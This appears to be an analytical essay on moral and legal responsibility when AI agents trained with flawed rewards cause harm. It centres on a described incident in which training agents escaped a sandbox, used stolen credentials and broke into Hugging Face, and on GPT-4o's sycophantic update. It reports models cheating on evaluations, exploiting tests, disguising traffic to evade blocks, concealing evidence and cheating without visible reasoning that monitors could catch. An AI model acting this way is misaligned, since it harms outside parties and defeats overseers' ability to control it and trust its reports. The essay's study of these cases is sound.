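If blame required actual foresight, careless people would usually escape it. A surgeon who forgets to count the swabs does not choose to leave one inside the patient, but is still to blame because counting was easy and part of the job. So the first premise of the argument is plausible only if it means that blame requires a fair chance to foresee and prevent the harm.

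A defender of the retribution gap can reply that ordinary carelessness falls below Danaher's standard, so the team that never read its records might deserve criticism but not the punishment that the patient's family wants. Danaher adds that large teams build most sophisticated robots, so each person may carry only a small part of the blame. Both points are fair, but neither applies only to learning machines. A driver who glances away for a second commits the same small fault whether he kills someone or hits nothing. People often want more punishment than anyone deserves, and *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions that desire with an argument meant to undermine the moral intuitions behind it.

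Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, writers who accept them without much concern, and writers who find them worrying. Tigard doubts that they exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. He may be right about how people will come to treat machines, but a defender of the gap can answer that a change in whom people blame does not change who deserves blame.

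Danaher's later *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues instead that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A tragic choice is one in which every option wrongs somebody, and handing it to a machine might spare a person from making it. Choosing a grader is seldom tragic in this sense, and reading the training records would have wronged nobody.

Someone can also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. Danaher discusses a similar proposal, modelled on the responsibility of military commanders, for senior managers of companies that release robots. If managers know the rule in advance, they have a reason to be cautious and to build in an off switch.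 He grants that this might fill the retribution gap, though he sees pitfalls.

Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for things the officer could not control. His objection is persuasive when the person took every reasonable precaution. If a director signs a statement accepting responsibility for a training run, she takes on a duty to find out what the grader rewards, and she deserves blame if she never asks. But signing does not make her guilty of a harm that nobody could have prevented.

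After a harm, there may be nobody who can explain what the system did, or no public body with the power to question those in charge. There may also have been nobody who thought it was their job to prevent the harm. Even where nobody deserves blame, organisations and governments can fix these problems by deciding who keeps the records, who answers questions and who can stop a run.

### Agents that knew the rules

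The argument also fails if the agents themselves deserve blame. Many of them recognised in writing that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues used automated tools to check 10 to 30 transcripts for cases where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and saw none. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

Some agents also reasoned in moral terms. One obtained a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided to do neither because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials. Another had promised to crash its own target program so that others could learn from the result, then tried to put this off. When a third agent urged it to keep its promise, it wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently crashed the program.

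Matthias takes his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, they hold that people control their conduct if they can recognise reasons to act differently, including moral reasons, and would act on at least some of them. The agents' writing shows a kind of recognition of such reasons. Moral considerations also seem to have sometimes affected their conduct, as with the agent that spared the servers and the one that dropped its plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected. In these respects the agents resemble people who know a rule and usually break it.

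But the passages do not show that the agents cared about anyone. Models learn from human writing, in which people about to do wrong often say that it is wrong, and a model can reproduce that pattern without caring about the victims. The written reasoning also may not have caused the conduct. Researchers could test this by deleting an agent's sentence about scope and letting the agent continue. If the agent still behaved the same way, the sentence had little effect on its decision.

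One agent's refusal while hundreds joined in doesn't prove much either. Models usually generate their words partly at random, so two copies in the same situation can act differently without either having made a free choice. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the way a person decides be their own. The developer shaped the agents' way of deciding through rewards. That alone doesn't show it wasn't their own, because upbringing shapes people too. But people can usually reconsider what they learned as children, and there is little evidence that the agents could do the same with what they learned in training.

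It is also unclear what blaming an agent would involve. Each agent in the attack was a separate run of one of two models. Blame could fall on a run, which has since ended, or on a model, most of whose other runs may have done nothing wrong. Sparrow mentions destroying a machine as a possible death penalty, but argues that this would be a punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. By that standard, OpenAI did not punish its research model by deactivating it. A penalty in training changes what a model does later, but it is not a punishment either, since nobody has shown that the model suffers from it.

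People's reactions are a poor guide to whether a robot deserves blame, because they depend on things that have no bearing on the question. In studies that Danaher cites, people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing, and blamed robots less when they looked less human. Danaher warns that companies could exploit these tendencies by designing robots that attract blame, so that the companies avoid it themselves.

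Even if agents turned out to be wrongdoers, the people who trained them could still be to blame. Chan and colleagues point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also think a developer probably deserves some blame when its system does harm, but that economic incentives and company culture contribute too.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Sometimes several people deserve blame, but nobody can establish who they are, or each contribution looks too small to matter. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how it affects computing, where large teams assemble software from parts that other people wrote. She listed blaming the computer as another obstacle to accountability. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes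 that when something goes wrong, people expect an account of what happened, but the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody deserves blame, so better records cannot identify a culprit. They can help with the problem of many hands, which is why the two problems need different remedies.

The scattered warnings before the July intrusion show that blame can be hard to assign when many people are involved. If each group at OpenAI acted reasonably on the warnings it had seen, nobody in those groups may deserve much blame. But somebody decided, or failed to decide, how the groups would share warnings, and that person could have been careless.

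Thompson's answer was to keep looking for individuals, since an official can be to blame for a contribution even when others contributed too. This partly answers Danaher's worry that blame will spread too thinly across a large team, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two engineers each notice a dangerous flaw and say nothing, the guilt of one doesn't halve the guilt of the other.

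When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator with little control over an automated system may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but Uber's choices had also contributed to the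 death, and she was the only person to face criminal punishment for it.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the easiest people to blame are the on-call staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the run, because they made one identifiable decision on one day. The rewards resulted from many earlier choices, so they are harder to connect with a particular person.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

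Employees of the US bank Wells Fargo gamed their sales targets. Managers pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, and employees who missed their targets risked losing their jobs. Thousands of them opened accounts or ordered cards that customers had not requested, which people at the bank called "gaming". Wells Fargo later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts between 2009 and 2016.

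The bank at first treated the problem as misconduct by individual employees. When regulators announced the first large penalties in September 2016, its chief executive, John Stumpf, denied that the bank had given staff an incentive to do wrong. Most of the consequences for senior people came later.

| Who | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Employees, mostly junior | The bank dismissed about 5,300 over roughly five years |
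| The bank | It paid $185 million in penalties in 2016, and $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations |
| John Stumpf, chief executive | He lost about $69 million in pay, and in 2020 he agreed to a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the branch business | She lost about $67 million in pay, agreed to a $17 million fine and an industry ban, and received three years' probation in 2023 for obstructing a bank examination |

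The bank also agreed to pay customers $142 million to settle a class action. According to the US Justice Department, top managers of the branch business had known since 2002 that the sales targets led to such practices. In the terms of the hospital example, the targets were a known flaw that the managers had left in place.

Sparrow claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Wells Fargo's employees were adults who decided to open false accounts, yet regulators also held executives responsible. Sparrow could reply that the executives answered only for their own conduct, such as keeping the targets and ignoring warnings, and not for the false accounts. That distinction is fair, but when a developer keeps a reward it knows to be faulty, its staff can still deserve blame for that decision, even if none of them chose what the agents did.

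By its own account, OpenAI found the rise in cheating only after the intrusion, so it seems more like the hospital team that did not read its records. But it had earlier warnings about agents escaping their sandboxes.

Another difference is that some Wells Fargo employees complained about the targets to their managers or the bank's ethics hotline, while none of the agents in July tried to alert a human. A developer in OpenAI's position therefore has to do more of the checking itself.

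Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of people over false accounts, but staff kept opening them while the sales targets remained. The bank dropped those targets for branch staff in late 2016. Withdrawing a model that cheats likewise leaves the incentive to cheat in place if the developer trains its successor with the same rewards.

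## Foreseeability and reasonable care

A developer that keeps a faulty reward may have to pay for the harm that follows, even if none of its staff deserves much moral blame. In the United States, an injured company's most obvious claim would be negligence, which would not need a new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, already applies to AI developers, although courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models.

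### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must prove all of them to win.

*Duty* is probably the easiest element to establish here. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. A developer that has its agents practise breaking into software can foresee that they might break into other people's software.

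To prove *breach*, the plaintiff has to identify something the developer did or failed to do and show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Showing that the agent cheated isn't enough. The plaintiff might argue that the developer never read its training records, or that it kept using a grader after seeing it reward break-ins. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that most of the proof is in the developer's own files. A plaintiff may therefore have to sue before finding out exactly what the developer did wrong.

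*Causation* has two parts. The harm must not have happened without the breach, and it must be the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the flawed rewards and one with corrected ones, would help with the first part. The flaw probably caused a given break-in if it accounts for more than half of all break-ins, so the flawed rewards must more than double the rate. Some American courts use the same doubling rule in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. For example, if 20 percent of runs ended in a break-in with the flawed rewards and 5 percent with the corrected ones, the plaintiff would succeed on this point, but not if correcting the rewards only reduced the rate to 12 percent.

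How hard causation is to prove depends on which breach the plaintiff alleges. In OpenAI's experiment, its usual product safeguards cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which is good evidence that their absence contributed to the intrusion. But OpenAI had a reason to switch the safeguards off, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It is harder to think of a good reason for leaving training records unread. A plaintiff who relied on that failure, however, would have to show that someone reading the records would have found and corrected the flaw, and that the correction would have prevented the attack.

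The last element is *damage* of a kind that courts compensate. The patient in the invented hospital case, whose cancer scan disappeared from the appointment book, was physically injured if the delay let a tumour grow. Hugging Face lost control of credentials and private code and had to clean up its systems. Weil considers these losses compensable, but many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so OpenAI could argue that it had damaged no property. Hugging Face may never test that argument in court, since its head, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for now, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

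### What developers knew by mid-2026

If nobody could have foreseen a harm, a negligence claim for it usually fails. Both sides would therefore argue about what OpenAI knew or should have known before July.

Specialists had known for years that systems trained by reward exploit loopholes. *Background*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "long known" and adds that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, searched its old test transcripts and found models looking up answers to hacking challenges on the internet. NIST identifies the models that succeeded in one set of challenges as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. GPT-5, the newer model, found the answer online more often.

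The most useful document for a plaintiff may be a competitor's: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, three months before the intrusion. It reports on a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. An older Claude model summarised the transcripts, and researchers read the summaries and some of the originals. Mythos Preview had sometimes got around network restrictions to reach the internet and download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, which would mean about 500 attempts and 100 successes in a million episodes. Instructing the model not to do such things did not always stop it.

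Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes similar conduct in a later model, which disguised the destination of its web traffic to get past a block. Its reasoning included an acknowledgement that this could count as evading security controls. Such evasions appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, but their discovery shows that a developer could detect this behaviour by looking for it.

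Besides the warnings on its network from May onwards, OpenAI had evidence about its own models. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, eleven days before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to deceive people, get around restrictions, or have another copy of itself conceal evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, so the company could hardly claim not to have known about these incidents.

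In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It had each model continue the opening parts of real coding sessions by its staff, using simulated tools, and had a monitor rate the results. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI judged the absolute rates to be low. In one case from monitoring of real use, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden stores of credentials and copied some to another machine without permission.

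According to the same card, OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no reason to expect agents to get into a company like Hugging Face. But most of the July agents ran on the unreleased research model, which was more capable than Sol, so a test of Sol gave limited reassurance about them.

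### How often current models cheat

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how badly cheating can distort a test. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating runs.

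| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate. The wide range matters for a negligence claim because a developer that uses tests to decide how strongly to contain a model may not know how capable the model is, while the cheating is itself a sign that the model needs containing.

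The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating on hacking tasks in which models search a simulated network for a hidden flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how another AI model read each transcript and marked any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and all of them sometimes tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

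| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 percent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 percent |

AISI treats these figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked if its systems had been less secure.

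AISI published its results after the intrusion, so the results can't prove what OpenAI knew in early July, but they are better evidence of what a developer could have found out. If each run has a 12.6 percent chance of containing an attempt, a tester who carefully reads 20 independent runs has about a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one. AISI also found that more capable models did not cheat more often, and concluded that training methods, which developers control, have a large influence on cheating.

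Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of work in their May 2026 study, although on older models. In one of their eight settings, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can meet it only by recording invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague. Every leading model they tested gamed its instructions in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least often. In the open models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 43 percent in non-coding settings and 301 percent in coding settings. The researchers had no access to the leading models' training records, so they could not tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded.

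Cheating rates are highest on impossible tasks. Anthropic charted its results for these tasks, and *Reward Hacking*, a set of outside notes on the April card, gives the figures. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5 percent of the time, or 20 percent when its instructions discouraged cheating.

An expert witness for the defence could cite *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). The paper graded 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour by how well each measured what it claimed to measure and how far its results would carry over to real use. It rated the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", because that evidence came from two studies that found low rates under artificial conditions. However, the paper covers systems released up to mid-2025, and its label describes the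 quality of the evidence rather than the size of the risk. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their systems, so regulators had already foreseen that risk in general terms.

Together, the studies make cheating easy to foresee, including attempts to escape a test environment. They provide much less evidence of how often agents attack a real outside company, because a web search for an answer and a break-in can each count as one cheating run.

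### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a danger does not oblige anyone to take every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that care is due when its burden B is less than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the loss L:

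B < P × L.

Precautions rarely remove a danger completely. If P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, the more exact condition is

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans a large hacking test. It could install a monitor that reads what the agents write and do, and stops any that leave their sandbox. The monitor would cost $400,000, including computing, staff to answer alarms, and delays from false ones. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance that agents will break into an outside company and cause $30 million of damage. With it, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. The monitor therefore saves an average of

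(0.02 − 0.004) × $30,000,000 = $480,000.

This is more than the monitor costs, so a reasonable developer would install it. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | P₀ | P₁ | L | Average saving | Is care due at $400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 0.4% | $30m | $480,000 | Yes |
| Break-in half as likely | 1% | 0.2% | $30m | $240,000 | No |
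| Half as likely, but twice as costly | 1% | 0.2% | $60m | $480,000 | Yes |
| Monitor misses half the break-ins | 2% | 1% | $30m | $300,000 | No |
| Second monitor added to the first | 0.4% | 0.08% | $30m | $96,000 | No |

The fourth row is a realistic worry for monitors that read only a model's reasoning. The Decoder reports that when Sol cheated in AISI's tests, its reasoning gave no sign of it in 40 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all for 87 percent of its cheating, because the model determines when to write its reasoning down. A monitor that also reads the agent's commands should miss less cheating, provided the agent has not forged them.

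Other precautions take so little effort that they make sense even if P is small. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not solve. In the test with the missing article, this cut the rate of invented answers to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 percent. The option to give up worked less well on programming problems with a faulty test. But it only requires adding a sentence to the instructions, so a developer that leaves it out would need a reason, such as a concern that agents would give up on hard but solvable tasks.

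### Why P and L are hard to estimate

The example gave a value for P, but a real developer has to estimate it from events that may be extremely rare for any single agent. Suppose the developer launches 30,000 agents, each with an independent chance *q* of breaking into an outside company. If *q* is one in ten million, the chance of at least one break-in is about 0.3 percent, and a monitor that stops four-fifths of break-ins would save about $72,000 on average, far less than it costs. If *q* is one in a million, the chance is about 3 percent and the average saving about $710,000. Whether the developer was negligent depends on which value of *q* is right.

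Testing cannot easily distinguish a low rate of break-ins from an even lower one. If *n* independent runs contain no break-in, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. AISI used 475 runs for GPT-5.4, and that many clean runs would rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the developer would have to run them somewhere a break-in could do no harm.

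The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, but the July agents shared tokens and exploits, so one agent's discovery made the others more dangerous. Developers also revise their estimates after an accident. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

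L is also uncertain, because a developer has to consider all the losses it could foresee, including ones that did not occur. If one break-in in a thousand caused $10 billion of damage, for example by shutting down a power grid, that possibility alone would add $10 million to the average loss. Nobody has enough experience to say whether one in a thousand is too high or far too low. Weil notes that the same escape could have done more damage than any developer could pay for if the agents had targeted critical infrastructure.

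Judges seldom give juries the formula. They usually ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors must weigh the danger against the burden of precautions without putting numbers on either. This helps plaintiffs somewhat, because a jury can find a precaution obviously worthwhile without agreeing on P.

### Was OpenAI careless?

Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards. But he doubts that relaxing them was clearly unreasonable, given what the company knew and the benefits of testing a less restricted model. OpenAI had written rules that forbade such conduct, had trained the models to follow them, and had isolated the test with very limited network access. Weil prefers strict liability, which would make OpenAI pay without proof of carelessness.

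Weil's doubt is reasonable with regard to the safeguards, because a developer that never tests a model without its filters cannot know what someone could do after removing them. But he was writing in the week of OpenAI's first disclosure, a month before OpenAI revealed in its technical report that agents had reached the internet in May and taken control of Artifactory in June. A plaintiff would now have a better argument, because a developer that turns off one protection depends more heavily on the others, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that its isolation had failed.

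The plaintiff does not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the particular weakness. OpenAI could reply that it rebuilt Artifactory before restarting and could not have blocked a weakness nobody had found yet, but a developer that has just seen agents break out through unknown weaknesses has reason to expect more of them. It could have waited for better monitoring or removed the impossible tasks. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have raised the alarm before the break-in. The cost of having that system running in early July is unknown, so B is missing from the public record too.

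OpenAI would gain little from arguing that different groups had seen different warnings, because courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects later cases to be easier for plaintiffs. He told the news agency AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of legal precedent, but that the next defendant could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said in The Straits Times. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests, so within two weeks the public knew of such incidents at two leading developers. Calo thinks a criminal case would probably fail because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness.

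Calo's point concerns foreseeability. A future plaintiff would still have to prove breach, because a developer could foresee another escape, take sensible precautions and suffer one anyway. But the developer could no longer argue that precautions were pointless because agents do not escape.

### No settled standard

In most industries, a court can compare the defendant with its competitors. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that failing to follow an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, while following the applicable regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Courts have little basis for such comparisons when an agent runs away. In The Straits Times, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, describes the standard of care as "all a bit unwritten" because no agent had broken out and hacked strangers before.

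A plaintiff could try to build a standard of care from what individual developers do. Anthropic reviewed transcripts while it was training its model, whereas OpenAI found the rise in cheating only after the intrusion. Such a review was therefore possible by April 2026, but one company's practice isn't an industry custom. Anthropic's review also didn't keep its own models from breaking into websites during tests.

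Testing a model before staff use it also has limits. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview away from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while several teams examined it. Anthropic later admitted that this check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff had started using the model. A sensible standard would therefore have to include monitoring during use.

Defendants could argue that nobody else took better precautions. Judge Learned Hand rejected that as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug companies did not supply them. The court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to graders that reward agents for going outside their permitted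 bounds, although radios were already a proven technology, while methods for stopping AI agents from cheating still work only some of the time.

### Hindsight and later repairs

Jurors would hear about the warnings of May and June already knowing the outcome. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who considered the question in advance thought it should, while more than half of those who learned that a flood had occurred thought the city had been negligent not to.

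The warnings OpenAI received look plain when listed in order, but its staff saw them among other alerts, and the incident response leaders did not know what the agents' messages meant. The best protection against hindsight is evidence recorded beforehand. METR's June evaluation provides such evidence, and it helps both sides. It records that OpenAI knew about the cheating and concealment. But METR, which had no stake in a later lawsuit, also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such open misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. OpenAI could argue that its staff were not careless to feel reassured when independent experts felt the same.

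A related question is whether a jury may hear about later repairs. After the intrusion, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for stopping safely or identifying a broken task. A juror could see this as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using such measures to prove negligence, because a company might otherwise hesitate to make its systems safer. But if OpenAI claimed that better monitoring had been impossible in July, the plaintiff could use the later system to show that it was feasible. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident while excluding the repairs that followed, so the jury might still hear about OpenAI's finding on the earlier alert.

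Rule 407 covers only measures that a company takes after the harm. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so the plaintiff could cite that repair to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, and OpenAI could cite it to show that it had responded. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company next year, Rule 407 would not cover the repairs of August 2026 either, because they would have come before that harm. If OpenAI had stopped using any of them, the plaintiff could ask why.

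## When a reward makes a product defective

Product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, focuses on what the developer sold, while negligence focuses on how carefully the developer behaved. Most American states apply strict liability to sellers of defective products, so someone hurt by a chatbot could win without proving that the developer was careless, for example in not reading the training records. But the chatbot would have to count as a product, and the behaviour it learned in training as a defect.

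### Defects and how courts recognise them

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked neck on one bottle in a million. A *design defect* is part of the intended design, so every copy has it. A *failure to warn* leaves users unaware of a danger they could not see. Plaintiffs often combine these claims. For example, the complaint in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability for design defect and strict liability for failure to warn as separate claims.

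American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. Under the *risk-benefit test*, the court considers whether a safer design was feasible at an acceptable cost and without losing too much usefulness. Many states require the plaintiff to identify that safer design. California allows both tests under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and its risk-benefit test is more favorable to plaintiffs because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

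### Is a reward part of the design?

Customers receive a trained model, or access to one, but not the reward used to train it, so a developer could argue that only the model can be defective. A plaintiff can accept that, show that the model is unsafe, and then use the reward as evidence of what the developer could have done differently. Choosing a reward is also a design decision, because developers do it to determine how the product will behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the choice and weighting of reward signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training".

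A court would more naturally treat reward hacking as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect, because every copy of a model has the same tendencies and there is no sound copy to compare it with. Reward hacking does look a little like a manufacturing defect, since the model departs from what its developer wanted, and OpenAI publishes its intended design in a rulebook called the Model Spec. A plaintiff who claimed a manufacturing defect would not have to propose a safer design.

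National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) argues that arguments about a safer design may not suit language models, because nobody programs their individual outputs. It cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This is a serious obstacle for a plaintiff who complains about a single sentence, but less so for one who complains about a tendency, since a developer can train a second model with a different reward and count how often each one misbehaves.

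### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

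The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a plan to put their savings into a food truck. The main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

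frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.375. At *w* = 0.25, the frank answer still leads by 0.70 to 0.60. Adding a second signal that scores answers just as users do, and that also takes 0.25 of the weight from the main reward, would leave the frank answer ahead if it were the only change. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.60.

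The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test required for launch measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the reward.

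### Reward hacking or a badly chosen target

If OpenAI meant the ratings to measure helpfulness, the model was reward hacking, because it earned high scores without being helpful. This also fits the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, since the flattering answer ranks above the frank one on the proxy but below it on the true goal. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar view in 2024, when they used political flattery as the mildest in a series of training tasks that a model could game.

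On the other view, the model did not hack its reward. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and users did like these answers. The model exploited no bug and deceived no grader, so the mistake was OpenAI's choice of target. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, also faulted that choice in a comment that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces. He called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

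A badly chosen target is hard to distinguish from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners collected exactly the points that the game offered, yet it is a standard example of reward hacking. The label affects how easily a plaintiff can prove a design defect. If the target was badly chosen, the obvious safer design is to give the ratings less weight, or none. If the model found a loophole that nobody knew about, the plaintiff has to show that a feasible grader would have closed it, which gives a developer facing a lawsuit a reason to call the behavior "hacking".

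Someone injured by the April update itself would have a promising claim under the risk-benefit test, because the safer design already existed and OpenAI restored it within days. OpenAI could reply that the older version was worse in other ways. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would bar the plaintiff from using the restoration to prove a defect, but California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

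The consumer-expectations test is less certain. Users preferred the flattering version, but they can still expect a chatbot not to encourage a dangerous plan. California courts also reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and chatbots may be too new for that.

A claim for failure to warn would have some support, since OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance and that its release notes gave too little information. But California requires warnings only about dangers that were known or knowable at the time. A plaintiff would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, which it might not have for a user in a mental health crisis.

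### The California cases

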